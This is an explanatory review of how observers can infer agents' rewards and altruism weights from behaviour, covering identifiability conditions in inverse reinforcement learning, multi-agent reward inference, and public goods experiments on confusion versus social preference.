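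$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_k} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_k} \end{pmatrix} = 2n - 1.$$

The unknowns are the values $v$ of the $n$ states in each environment, $2n$ in total. The rank is the number of independent equations for finding them. One unknown always remains because adding a constant to the reward never changes the policy in this setting. In the pricing example, doubling both $b$ and $c$ failed because it repeated an equation the researcher already had.

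The rank condition often holds. Rolland and colleagues generated random environments with 18 states and five actions, and the rank was the required 35 in all 100 attempts. On a grid of 100 squares, the condition held for two versions that differed only in whether the agent moved at random 40% or 20% of the time. It also held when the agents shared the same grid but discounted the future differently. With real data, the condition alone is not enough, because two nearly identical environments can satisfy it and still give unreliable estimates, as with the prices of 1 and 1.1.

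Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of demonstrators is enough to fully identify the reward if part of the state changes independently of everything else, including what the agent does. The weather and the clock in the kitchen game are examples. A player might love or hate the last ten seconds, but they arrive whatever the player does, so we can't tell which from the player's choices.

The reward is much easier to recover when we restrict what it can depend on. In a model of a firm's investment with 400 states, Rolland and colleagues found a rank of 552, short of the 799 they needed, because the firm's productivity changes independently of its decisions. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features (output, existing capital and new investment), they could recover the weights exactly. The altruism weight is a restriction of the same kind. It reduces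 the reward function to the helper's points, the neighbour's points and one number that weighs them against each other, which is why two prices were enough. But if the researcher leaves out a motive that people have, as in the example of the cook with a bonus for giving, the equations can still have a unique solution that is wrong.

These theorems also require the reward to be the same in both environments, which is hard to satisfy for altruism. Comparing Latino players in one kitchen with White players in another wouldn't help, because it would assume the two groups have the same reward, which is what the comparison is meant to test. Observing the same person in both environments would be better, but the first experience can change what the person wants, as meeting a generous partner in Round 2 may have done.

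A deadline can sometimes replace the second environment. Cao and colleagues show that if the reward stays the same over time but the task ends at a fixed moment, changes in behaviour as the end approaches can identify the reward up to a constant. Their result requires that the observer knows the final reward and that the agent can reach every state and has enough variety in its actions. In the last seconds of a kitchen round, neither cook has time to finish another soup, so a player gives up nothing by passing an onion and helps nobody. A player who still passes onions may value the act itself. The kitchen study's inputs leave out the time remaining, so its method could not use this information.

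Researchers may need only a few environments to infer an agent's rewards if they can design those environments. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes an algorithm for a learner who can observe the agent in any environment. The number of environments it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of states. The paper treats the fact that the same preferences can be written as different reward functions as a superficial ambiguity, and concentrates on the ambiguity that better experiments can remove.

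### Harmless in one kitchen, harmful in the next

Skalse and Abate prove that if the observer's model of choice is right, shaping and redistribution don't change how the reward ranks policies in the original task. A program trained on the learned reward would therefore behave as well as one trained on the true reward. They also prove that this guarantee no longer holds when the transition probabilities change, even slightly.

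If a new neighbour uses every onion, passing one is worth 2 points to the kind cook and nothing to the malicious one. A much smaller change is enough to affect a third cook, who gets 1,000 points when the neighbour uses the onion and loses 998 when the neighbour ignores it. With a neighbour who uses half the onions, passing is worth an average of 1 point to this cook, as it is to the other two, so all three behave the same way. If the neighbour uses 51% of the onions, passing is worth about 21 points to the third cook, and if the neighbour uses 49%, it is worth about −19. Nobody is likely to have such extreme preferences, but behaviour in the original kitchen can't rule them out. A researcher needs a prior, or a limit on the size of the rewards, to do that.

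Shaping is safe under new transition probabilities if the program recalculates the extra reward from the state it actually reaches, but not if the researcher stores that reward as a fixed value for an action. Suppose the learned function gives 1.9 points for putting an onion down. In a new kitchen with a sloping counter, where half the onions roll onto the floor, the recalculated extra reward would average 0.95. The stored one would still be 1.9, so a program using it would pass too many onions.

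A change in patience also breaks the cancellation. The discounted sum of the shaped rewards 1.9, −0.1 and −2 is zero when $\gamma$ is 0.95. For a less patient agent with $\gamma$ at 0.8, the sum is 0.54, an incentive to pass. At 0.99 it is −0.16, a penalty. The potential can be as large as the researcher likes, so these errors have no upper limit. Skalse and Abate prove that, after any change in the discount factor, two functions that fitted the original behaviour equally well can differ as much as any two reward functions can. The only exception is an environment where actions have no effect on what happens next.

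The same problem can affect economic forecasts. Rawat and Rust describe research on Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had varied too little for past data to show what a cut would do, so the researchers estimated drivers' preferences under the existing tax and used them to simulate the effects of other taxes. If two sets of preferences fit the existing market equally well but predict different responses to a cut, the simulated result depends on which set the estimation method happened to produce.

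Such predictions do not always require identifying the reward completely. Rolland and colleagues show that a learned reward will work in a new environment exactly when observing a demonstrator there would not narrow the set of possible rewards any further. They tested this on a grid where wind pushed the agent. The wind changed independently of the agent, so they could never identify the reward completely. Each demonstrator acted under a different pattern of wind. Each additional one narrowed the set, up to the fourth, and more demonstrators did not narrow it further. The reward learned from these four produced the best policy under a pattern of wind that none of them had experienced.

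In the kitchen, the neighbour plays the role of the wind, but also responds to what the player does. Replacing the neighbour changes the environment because it changes what happens to a passed onion. Villin and Dimitrakakis find that shaping remains a problem with several agents even if the observer knows how altruistic each one is. They reduce the problem by changing the agents' partners.

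## Telling altruism from own goals when agents interact

In the onion game, the neighbour was a program following a script, but a human neighbour would have goals too. An observer of two people has to infer what each wants for themselves and how much weight each gives to what the other wants, and the second inference depends on the first. For example, a cook who keeps leaving onions on the counter may care about the neighbour's soups, or may simply like putting onions there. Villin and Dimitrakakis ask when an observer can tell these motives apart.

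### The reward and the equilibrium

Their setting is a Markov game, a sequential decision problem with several agents, each with its own reward function. All the agents act at once, and the next state depends on everybody's actions. In a group of $n$ agents, the reward of agent $i$ is

$$R_i = r_i(s, a_i) + \frac{\lambda_i}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq i} r_k(s, a_k)$$

Each agent's intrinsic reward $r$ depends on the state and that agent's own action. If every agent's weight is −1, the rewards add up to zero and the game is purely competitive. If every agent's weight is $n-1$, all agents have the same reward and form a team.

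With several agents, the value of an action depends on what the others will do. Passing an onion is worth more to an altruist if the neighbour tends to use it. Villin and Dimitrakakis therefore assume a quantal response equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is a softmax response to the others' actual policies:

$$\pi_i(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\beta\,\bar{Q}_i(s,a)\big)$$

Here $\bar{Q}_i(s,a)$ is the value of the action averaged over what the others do. People make mistakes in this equilibrium, but nobody is systematically wrong about how the others behave. This assumption is more plausible for chefs who have shared a kitchen for months than for strangers in their first minute of an online game.

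Villin and Dimitrakakis state that a given set of rewards has only one such equilibrium. They cite *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove, 2021), which proves this for a class of competitive games. However, *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (2020) finds separate branches of equilibria in coordination games. For example, suppose two cooks each choose one of two counters and both get 1 point if they choose the same one. At a precision of 3, both choose the left counter 93% of the time in one equilibrium, both choose the right counter 93% of the time in another, and they choose each counter half the time in a third.

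This affects the inference less than it might seem to, because the equations linking rewards to behaviour hold at every equilibrium. It matters when a researcher has to compute behaviour from a candidate reward function or wants to predict what a new pair of cooks will do.

### What a single group leaves open

Freihaut and Ramponi (2024) show in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that one equilibrium can reveal little about agents' rewards. In their example, two hunters each choose stag or hare. A hunter earns $A$ if both choose stag, $D$ if both choose hare, $B$ for choosing hare alone and $C$ for choosing stag alone. If both always hunt stag and never err, an observer learns that $A \geq B$, because stag must pay at least as well as hare when the other hunter chooses stag, but $C$ and $D$ could have any value.

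Noise in the hunters' choices helps here, as it did with a single cook. Suppose the hunters have known precisions of 0.5 and 1, and choose stag 78% and 89% of the time. The observer can then solve two equations to find that $A - B$ is 3 and $D - C$ is 1. But the observer still can't determine $A - C$, the amount a stag hunter gains when the other joins in. A hunter's choices reveal how that hunter ranks their own options, and neither hunter chooses what the other does. This is a problem for studying altruism, because to say that one hunter joined in for the other's sake, we need to know that joining in benefited the other.

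Freihaut and Ramponi conclude that an observer can't identify the rewards without further assumptions, because rewards depend on combinations of actions while each policy covers only one agent's actions. They consider assuming that the reward splits into separate parts for each player's action. Villin and Dimitrakakis's formula has this form, so help can benefit the neighbour only through the state it produces, such as an onion on the counter. The neighbour's behaviour gives evidence of what that state is worth to them.

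In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the altruism weights are −1 by definition. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) gives conditions under which equilibrium behaviour in these games identifies a unique reward function. Outside zero-sum games, some ambiguity remains even if the observer knows every agent's altruism weight. By Proposition 1 of Villin and Dimitrakakis, the equilibrium of a single group then identifies the intrinsic rewards only up to potential-based shaping, with the other agents' behaviour treated as part of the environment.

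### Why new partners help

Suppose passing an onion costs a cook 1 point, and the neighbour values the resulting soup at 1 point. A cook who weights the neighbour's reward by $\lambda = 0.5$ values passing at $0.5 - 1 = -0.5$. So does a cook with $\lambda = 0$ who gets half a point from the act of passing. At a precision of 2, both pass 27% of the time. With a neighbour who values the soup at 2 points, the altruist is indifferent and passes half the time, while the cook who enjoys passing still does so 27% of the time.

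Changing the neighbour has the same effect as changing how much the agent gives up by helping, and it doesn't require redesigning the kitchen. It also changes the consequences of each action, so extra rewards that cancel out with a neighbour who collects onions immediately will generally not cancel out with one who leaves them lying.

Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that if the altruism weights are known and an agent appears in two sufficiently different groups, the observer can recover its intrinsic reward up to shifts that depend on the state but not on the action. These shifts remain because an altruist's behaviour also reflects other agents' rewards, which are still uncertain. If every agent appears in two such groups, the observer can recover each agent's intrinsic reward up to a constant.

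By Theorem 1, the observer doesn't need to know the weights in advance. Observing each agent in two sufficiently different groups is enough to identify every altruism weight exactly and every intrinsic reward up to a constant. This requires only one more agent than the game has players. In a two-player game, for example, three agents can form three pairs, with each agent in two of them.

"Sufficiently different" means that the groups pass the rank test that Rolland and colleagues used for pairs of environments, except that the difference now lies in how the partners behave. The groups pass if every change to an agent's long-run values, other than adding a constant, would change its behaviour with at least one set of partners. Two partners who behave identically count as one, even if their motives differ. As with pairs of environments, the test fails if the state includes a clock. Villin and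 Dimitrakakis acknowledge that the condition is hard to check in practice, and recommend simply observing several groups.

In the proof, an observer gets one agent's altruism weight wrong and tries to keep the predicted behaviour right by changing something else. Adjusting the agent's long-run values doesn't work, because the rank condition allows only constant adjustments and the error varies from state to state. Adjusting the agent's intrinsic reward could hide the error with one partner, but the same adjustment fails with a different partner, who gains different amounts in different states. The remaining option is to rescale the partners' intrinsic rewards, for instance by halving them if the observer has doubled the agent's weight. But the partners would then seem to care less about their own goals than their behaviour indicates.

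The theorem also requires partners with goals of their own. If a cook's partners have none, $\lambda$ multiplies zero and has no effect on the cook's behaviour. The scripted neighbours in the onion game had no goals, so a player's weight on their rewards has no meaning until a researcher decides what those rewards are.

### The common unit behind the altruism weight

The step about rescaling the partners' rewards works only if the observer knows how precisely they choose. Villin and Dimitrakakis give all agents the same precision, "for simplicity". If agents can differ in precision, and the observer doesn't know by how much, two cooks can behave identically under very different altruism weights:

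| | Account A | Account B |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a soup to cook 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Precision of cook 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Altruism weight of cook 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Value of a soup to cook 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Precision of cook 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Altruism weight of cook 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| How often cook 1 gives up a soup so that cook 2 gets one | 27% | 27% |
| How often cook 2 gives up a soup so that cook 1 gets one | 27% | 27% |

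In account B, cook 1's intrinsic reward and altruism weight are twice as large and the precision is half as large. Precision multiplied by reward is therefore the same as before:

$$\frac{\beta_1}{2}\,\big(2r_1 + 2\lambda_1 r_2\big) = \beta_1\big(r_1 + \lambda_1 r_2\big)$$

Cook 2 gives half as much weight to a reward that is twice as large, so nothing changes for cook 2 either:

$$r_2 + \frac{\lambda_2}{2}\,(2r_1) = r_2 + \lambda_2 r_1$$

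These equations hold in every state, so more traces of the two cooks together would not help. In account A, the cooks are equally considerate, while in account B, cook 1 gives the other cook's reward four times as much weight as cook 2 does. The weights have the same signs and the same product, 0.25, in both accounts, but the accounts differ in the size of each cook's weight.

$\lambda$ compares one person's reward with another's, so both rewards need a common unit. Economists call this an interpersonal comparison of utility, and many have doubted that choices alone can support one. In a laboratory game, the unit can be dollars. When an observer has to learn the intrinsic rewards from behaviour, the assumption of equal precision supplies the unit. Under this assumption, a reward is equally large for two people if it changes the odds of their choices by the same factor. A clumsy cook who badly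 wants soups therefore looks the same as a careful cook who mildly wants them.

*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) studies the same trade-off between reward and precision in zero-sum games. They resolve it by fixing the overall size of the reward in advance. Even when they set that size wrong by a factor of between 0.1 and 10, their method still recovered the relative importance of the reward's features. Such an error is fairly harmless with one shared reward function and one precision, but it changes the altruism weights when each agent has a separate reward function. Suppose both cooks have a weight of 0.5 but cook 1 is ten times less precise than cook 2. An observer who assumes equal precision would estimate weights of 0.05 for cook 1 and 5 for cook 2.

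Differences of this size may be plausible. *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2023) notes that estimates of precision can differ by an order of magnitude between games. This variation is across games rather than across people in the same game, but it suggests that precision is unlikely to be a universal constant. Two cooks with different amounts of practice could easily differ in precision.

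If the observer doesn't know the precision but it is the same for every agent, the altruism weights are unaffected. Doubling all the intrinsic rewards and halving the shared precision leaves both the predicted behaviour and every $\lambda$ unchanged.

Limits on the size of rewards could also help fix their scale. Villin and Dimitrakakis keep all intrinsic rewards between 0 and 1 in their experiments, which can rule out doubling a person's rewards but not halving them. To fix the scale, the observer would have to assume that each person's rewards span the whole range, so that the gap between the best and worst outcomes is the same for both cooks. This may be reasonable if both cooks love the game, but it is less so if one of them is bored.

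A third agent can also help. Suppose three cooks work in all three possible pairs, and the observer rescales cook $i$'s intrinsic reward by a factor $k_i$. To keep cook 1's behaviour unchanged, cook 1's altruism weight must be multiplied by $k_1/k_2$ with cook 2 and by $k_1/k_3$ with cook 3. If cook 1 has the same non-zero weight for both, $k_2$ must equal $k_3$. The same argument for the other cooks makes all three factors equal, which leaves the altruism weights unchanged.

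The ambiguity in the table therefore disappears in the theorem's setting, even with unequal precisions, as long as all three cooks give some weight to one another. But this depends on each cook caring equally about both partners. If cook 1 may like cook 2 better than cook 3, every rescaling is possible again. An observer who can't assume equal precision can assume equal treatment of partners instead, but either assumption may be false of real people.

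### Two ways of fitting the weights

Villin and Dimitrakakis propose two Bayesian methods. Both return a distribution over intrinsic rewards and altruism weights and can combine traces from several groups.

To compute the direct reward posterior, the program finds the equilibrium that each candidate set of rewards implies for every group, then calculates the probability of the recorded actions under that equilibrium. It averages over possible values of the shared precision. Solving for an equilibrium at every step is slow, and if there is more than one equilibrium, the program may find one that the agents weren't playing.

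The policy-oriented reward posterior starts from behaviour instead. It first infers each group's policies from the traces, without reference to rewards. It then scores each candidate set of rewards by how close those policies come to being good choices under it. The more successful version measures closeness with a "policy stability gap":

$$\Delta = \max_i \sum_s D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_i(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\sigma_i(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

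Here $\sigma_i$ is the softmax response that agent $i$ would make to the policies observed in the group, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. At an equilibrium the gap is zero. The probability of a set of rewards falls exponentially as the gap grows, so the true rewards can remain plausible even if agents depart somewhat from equilibrium.

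This version doesn't have to solve for an equilibrium. On the larger random games it took 384 seconds, compared with 6,200 for the direct method. Villin and Dimitrakakis describe it as free of restrictive assumptions about rationality. This slightly overstates the case, because the method still evaluates policies by their distance from a softmax response. They also say it is unclear whether their gap measures capture human irrationality.

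### Recovering altruism in random games

The main test used the random three-player games described earlier, with four agents who could form four groups of three. Each method received 200 traces of 1,000 steps. Methods that used all four groups got 50 traces from each, and the others got all 200 from a single group, so any advantage from using several groups comes from their variety. As before, random guessing has an error of 1.

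| Method | Altruism error, four groups | Altruism error, one group |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-oriented, stability gap | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Policy-oriented, gain from best response | 0.392 | 1.431 |
| Direct | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| MAMQL | not tested | 0.855 |
| MAAIRL | not tested | 3.313 |

Using data from four groups instead of one cut the best method's altruism error by a factor of about 15 and its error in intrinsic rewards by a factor of about seven. The rival methods had data from only one group, but they were given the true precision, which the Bayesian methods had to infer. The fairest comparison for MAMQL is therefore with the best method's single-group error of 0.352, which is still less than half of MAMQL's.

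In theory, the direct method should have been unable to separate altruism from intrinsic reward with a single group, yet its error was only 0.059, which Villin and Dimitrakakis call surprising. This is probably because the simulated intrinsic rewards were all exactly 0 or 1, and the method was restricted to rewards between those limits. Most shaping would push some rewards below 0 or above 1, so the limits rule out many of the alternatives that the theory allows. Human rewards don't have known limits like these. The direct method also did worse in four-player games, where its error grew as it received more traces.

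In the same four-player games, the other methods had great difficulty with a single group, but using five groups substantially reduced the ambiguity. Adding more groups involved a trade-off, because the total number of traces was fixed and each group had fewer.

An error of 0.024 is small compared with guessing, but the weights ranged from −5 to 5. If random guessing means drawing a number from that range, the typical error was about 0.6. This is accurate enough to distinguish a devoted altruist from a saboteur, but not a self-interested agent from one with a weight of 0.5. Most differences that a study of human groups would look for are probably no larger than 0.5.

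Villin and Dimitrakakis report in an appendix that both methods struggled when the prior on intrinsic rewards was very tight or very loose. With a nearly flat prior, their estimates of intrinsic rewards were no better than guesses. Both methods also struggled when the agents behaved almost randomly or almost perfectly. Estimates of altruism were more sensitive to such settings than estimates of intrinsic rewards.

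### Kind partners for unfriendly chefs

An experiment in a simulated kitchen with three chefs tested whether inferred rewards could produce helpful behaviour that nobody had demonstrated. Two of the three chefs worked each shift. One chef got a reward for delivering soups, another for cooking them, and the third for both. Their altruism weights were between −0.25 and 0.

After inferring the chefs' intrinsic rewards, Villin and Dimitrakakis replaced one chef in a pair with a program that maximised the replaced chef's inferred reward plus a weight times the remaining chef's inferred reward. The remaining chef now acted purely for itself. They varied the weight from −8 to 8 and recorded how well that chef did.

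With rewards inferred by their best method from all three pairings, the program helped or hindered almost exactly as it would have with the true rewards. With rewards from MAMQL, raising the program's altruism weight did not make the remaining chef better off, and sometimes made the chef worse off. The weight worked as intended, but it multiplied a mistaken estimate of what the chef wanted. Suppose a spiteful chef sometimes stands in front of the pot to block a colleague, and the observer concludes that this chef likes standing there. A program meant to help the chef will then keep that spot free, when the chef would rather have a soup to deliver.

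Most of the improvement came from seeing the chefs in different pairings. When Villin and Dimitrakakis gave their own best method only one pairing, its error in the remaining chef's performance was 0.330, compared with 0.025 with all three pairings and 0.450 for MAMQL.

The kitchen experiment tests only the inferred intrinsic rewards, because the researchers set the program's altruism weight themselves. The chefs' own weights were harder to recover. If the reported error of 0.008 uses the same −5 to 5 scale as before, the typical error was around 0.3, which is more than the whole range of the chefs' true weights, and guessing zero for every chef would have been more accurate. A researcher could therefore build an altruistic partner for these chefs without being able to tell which of them was spiteful.

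### When people don't know what others want

These agents were all simulated, and they knew one another's intrinsic rewards. Villin and Dimitrakakis consider this assumption reasonable for people who are familiar with each other, and point out that without it, behaviour would change as the agents learned. Strangers have to guess each other's rewards, and one obvious way is to imagine themselves in the other's place.

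In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) built agents that each learn a model of their own reward and apply it to what they see happening to the others. Each agent uses the resulting estimates in place of the others' true rewards, for example in a formula for inequity aversion. The researchers tested this approach in three games in which selfish learners cooperate too little. In two of them, the best of these agents did about as well collectively as agents with access to the true rewards. In the third, which requires players to leave apples uneaten so that more can grow, agents with access to the true rewards achieved a higher total.

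The agents in those experiments valued the same things, so an agent could get the right answer by imagining itself in another's place. Mohamed and colleagues then ran a version of a river-cleaning game in which two of the five agents valued each apple twice as much as the others did. The self-referencing agents still cooperated, and they shared the proceeds more evenly than agents with the true rewards. But neither kind of agent let those who valued apples more have more of them.

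Agents can evidently act on concern for others without knowing what the others want, which would mislead an observer who assumes they do know. Suppose a cook with $\lambda = 0.5$ values a soup at 1 point and assumes everyone else does too. This cook passes onions 27% of the time both to a neighbour who values soups at 1 point and to one who values them at 2. The cook who had no concern for others but enjoyed passing behaved the same way. The observer would therefore put the first cook's altruism weight at zero, although this cook cares about both neighbours and is wrong only about how much the second one values soups.

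People can also be wrong about what others will do. A cook who keeps an onion may be selfish, or may believe the neighbour would ignore it. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MA-UITD*, model beliefs about others' behaviour separately from preferences, so a researcher can change one without changing the other. But when they fit the model, they assume that each agent's beliefs match how the others actually behaved.

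Zhang and colleagues applied their method to recordings of real animals foraging together, and found different rewards for leaders and followers. Citing Freihaut and Ramponi, they look for a set of rewards compatible with the behaviour, and don't claim that these are the animals' true rewards. Their reward functions can give value to any arrangement of the animals, such as being close to a companion, and have no separate altruism weight. This avoids assuming that concern for others takes one particular form, but a follower's reward for staying close could reflect affection, safety or a hope of finding food.

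Villin and Dimitrakakis's approach is also harder to apply to people because it relies on changing an agent's partners while the agent's altruism stays the same. People's altruism can depend on how a partner behaves, as it did for Charness and Rabin's subjects. Suppose a cook gives a friend's reward a weight of 0.5 and a stranger's a weight of zero, and both partners value a soup at 1 point. At a precision of 2, the cook passes 27% of onions to the friend and 12% to the stranger. No single weight fits both rates if the partners value soup equally, so an observer who assumes one weight may wrongly conclude that the stranger values soup less.

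An experimenter could avoid some of these problems by keeping the same two people together and changing the price of helping instead. If the payments are in dollars and both people know them, the cook has less to guess about and less reason to feel differently about the neighbour, and the dollars provide the common unit. $\lambda$ would then describe how the cook trades their own dollars against the neighbour's. This can differ from how the cook weighs the neighbour's welfare if one of them needs the money more.

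## Noise, confusion and changing intentions

Paying both cooks in dollars would give an observer a common unit for their rewards, but the observer would still need to know how the cooks choose actions based on what they want. The softmax rule treats mistakes as random, but many mistakes are systematic. A player who misunderstands the rules may make the same mistake in every round, and an observer using softmax will interpret it as a preference.

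### Telling goals from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could learn without assuming anything about how people choose. They describe a person as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The observer sees only the result, $p(R)$. If a cook passes every onion, all of these pairs fit:

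| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Does what is best according to the reward | Values the neighbour's soups |
| Does what is worst according to the reward | Dislikes the neighbour's soups |
| Passes every onion, whatever the reward | Zero everywhere |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for passing, 0 for anything else |

Any reward function can fit any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that policy. A program designed to help the cook is therefore not guaranteed to do so. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Everitt and others to show that, whatever the program does, its loss under some compatible reward function is at least half the largest possible loss.

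Watching the cook in more kitchens doesn't remove this ambiguity, because reversing both the planner and the reward leaves behaviour unchanged in every kitchen. The earlier method of observing help at two levels of sacrifice gave a single answer only because it assumed that people want points for themselves. Without that assumption, the same choices would also fit a cook who dislikes anyone getting points and usually picks the worse option.

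Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the absurd pairs, because they are always close to the simplest available. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Any program that outputs a compatible pair can also compute the policy by applying the planner to the reward. A little more code then turns the policy into one of the absurd pairs, such as a planner that always returns this policy and a reward of zero.

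A realistic pair is probably much longer, because it has to specify the size of every human bias. In one cited experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and the proofs assume a programming language in which a few basic operations are short. But the reversed pair is a problem even if the conjecture is false, because it is about as complex as the realistic pair. A preference for simplicity therefore can't distinguish a kind cook from a spiteful one who always does the opposite of what they want.

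People do infer one another's goals, though, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must therefore share "normative assumptions", which are not learned from observation. They hope that a few minimal ones, together with enough data, will suffice. That seems reasonable for laboratory games, where assuming that players want money and aren't trying to fail already excludes the reversed cook, but not a self-interested player who has misread the instructions.

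Another response is to learn the planner from data. Skalse and Abate describe work by Shah and others that learned how people choose and what they want in two separate steps, but faced significant practical difficulties. Separating the steps is easiest when the researcher already knows what the person wants in some tasks. For altruism, a game in which nobody else can benefit is close to such a task.

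### How wrong a model of choice can be

No model of choice will be exactly right. Skalse and Abate point out that a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science. They therefore derive, for each of the standard models, necessary and sufficient conditions for how far a demonstrator's behaviour may depart from the model before the inferred reward becomes faulty. The conditions concern the models themselves, so they apply to any algorithm that uses those models.

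If the observer fits the whole reward function, assuming the wrong precision changes only its scale, but assuming the wrong discount factor can make a patient cook look altruistic. The points-only cook with a discount factor of 0.95 and a precision of 1 passed 17% of onions. If the discount factor is really 0.99, the cook loses only 0.53 points by waiting for the later soup, instead of 1.59, and passes 37%. An observer who assumes 0.95 would wrongly conclude that this cook gets about 1.1 points from giving.

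Researchers have tried to make models of human choice more realistic. Most IRL methods assume a constant discount factor and indifference to risk, but people tend to discount the near future more steeply than the distant future and are often sensitive to risk. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and others in which wrong models of choice led to large errors in the inferred reward, while better models reduced the errors. More realistic models are therefore worth pursuing even if they are never perfect.

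They also cite work by Freedman and others on observers who are wrong about which options a person is choosing between, an error that can be catastrophic. This could easily happen in the onion game. Suppose 40% of players don't realise that they can use the counter to pass onions, and the rest pass 27% of theirs. The overall rate is then 16%. If precision is 2, and helping loses the player 1 point and gains the neighbour 1 point, the players who understand have an altruism weight of 0.5. An observer who assumes that everyone understands would estimate 0.18. Confusion hides concern for others in this case, though in other games it can be mistaken for such concern.

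### Paying into a pot that helps nobody

In a public goods game, each member of a group receives some money and decides how much to pay into a shared pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among the players. In a common version, four players have 20 units each and the multiplier is 1.6, so every unit paid in returns 0.4 to each player. The contributor loses 0.6, while the other three gain 1.2 between them. A player who cares only about their own money should therefore pay in nothing, whatever the others do, but one who values each other player's money more than half as much as their own should pay in everything.

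In public goods experiments, most people pay in something, and many pay in more when others do. Economists call this second group conditional cooperators and often attribute their behaviour to a concern for fairness. To test whether the motive is social at all, Houser and Kurzban (2002), in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, had people play in groups where they knew all the other members were computers, so the money they paid in benefited nobody else. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, found the same types of player in games with computers as in games with people, and that players who misunderstood the game cooperated more.

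*The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin, 2022) repeated the comparison with 845 people in Lausanne. Each person played once with other people and once with computers that contributed at random. They used the strategy method, in which players state in advance how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others.

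| | With people | With computers |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution | 34% | 30% |
| Conditional cooperators | 76% | 69% |
| Players who never paid anything | 10% | 17% |
| Average correlation with the others' contributions | 0.68 | 0.60 |

Only 7% of players cooperated conditionally with people and gave nothing to computers, the behaviour expected of players who care about fairness and fully understand the game. Leaving boxes unchanged doesn't fully explain this result, because 70% of players still gave something to the computers when every box started at zero.

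A rough calculation shows how much the computer game can change an estimate of altruism. It treats each unit of money as a separate softmax choice with precision $\beta$, where $\lambda$ is the weight on each other player's money. The computer game gives $-0.6\beta = \log(0.30/0.70)$, so $\beta$ is about 1.4. The game with people gives $\beta(1.2\lambda - 0.6) = \log(0.34/0.66)$, so $\lambda$ is about 0.11. An observer who had only the game with people and assumed a $\beta$ of 5 would have estimated $\lambda$ at 0.39.

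This calculation treats confusion as random error, but the correlations in the table suggest that it is systematic. Players matched the contributions of computers almost as closely as those of people. Under a softmax model, this would look like a taste for matching others, but a player who thinks that matching earns more money would behave the same way.

Many players seem to misunderstand how to maximise their earnings. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, asked 616 people whether someone who wanted to earn the most in a single round should base their contribution on what the others pay. Only 25% correctly answered no. Before the main game, 82% had paid money into a pot shared with computers that played at random.

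Over the next nine rounds with people, contributions fell from 49% to 18% in groups that saw only their own earnings, and from 47% to 29% in groups that saw only what others had contributed. Showing players earnings as well as contributions also made the decline faster, although players who understood the game could have worked out their earnings themselves. This is good evidence that some players were learning how the game worked. In *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and West reach a similar conclusion from 237 published games.

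Confusion is less convincing as a complete explanation. When Burton-Chellew and Guérin asked players about their motives, 54% chose making as much money as possible, but 28% chose avoiding unequal outcomes and 12% chose helping the group. Of the 153 people who answered the payoff question correctly, 75 still gave money to the computers at the end. These 75 may have misunderstood something else, or been following a habit or a norm.

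### The dispute over training

If confusion causes the cooperation, better instructions should reduce it. In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) gave players more training before the game. Players then contributed significantly more when playing with people than with computers, and the mix of behavioural types also differed. The researchers conclude that social preferences are crucial when people play with people, and suggest that social norms may explain why players contribute when playing with computers.

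Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, dispute this reading. Players had to pass a quiz before starting, and only 2.5% to 4% then misunderstood the game by Wang and colleagues' preferred measure, a question about how much to contribute when the others have put in 30 units. But in the second experiment, 74% wrongly answered the older question about whether the best contribution depends on what others do. Strømland and colleagues suggest that some players may believe their choice can influence the others within the same round. Such a player could answer the first question correctly, because it fixes the others' contribution, but get the older one wrong.

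Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, object that the experiments had no comparison group that received ordinary instructions, so the effect of the training can't be measured. They also note that players still gave substantial amounts to computers. Wang, Li and colleagues answer in *Reply to Strømland et al.* that experimenters should minimise confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation.

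Both sides could be partly right. The extra money that trained players give to people is evidence of a social motive, but it doesn't show that the rest of their contributions have one. For someone trying to infer altruism, the size of that extra amount matters more than whether it is statistically significant.

However, computers are an imperfect control. *Computer anthropomorphisation in a socio-economic dilemma* reports that people cooperated about as often with a computer as with a person, but defected 16% more against a roulette wheel. Participants may have treated the computer as something that could respond to them. This is less of a concern in the Lausanne experiments, where players were told that the computers chose at random, but a dice roll might still be a better comparison.

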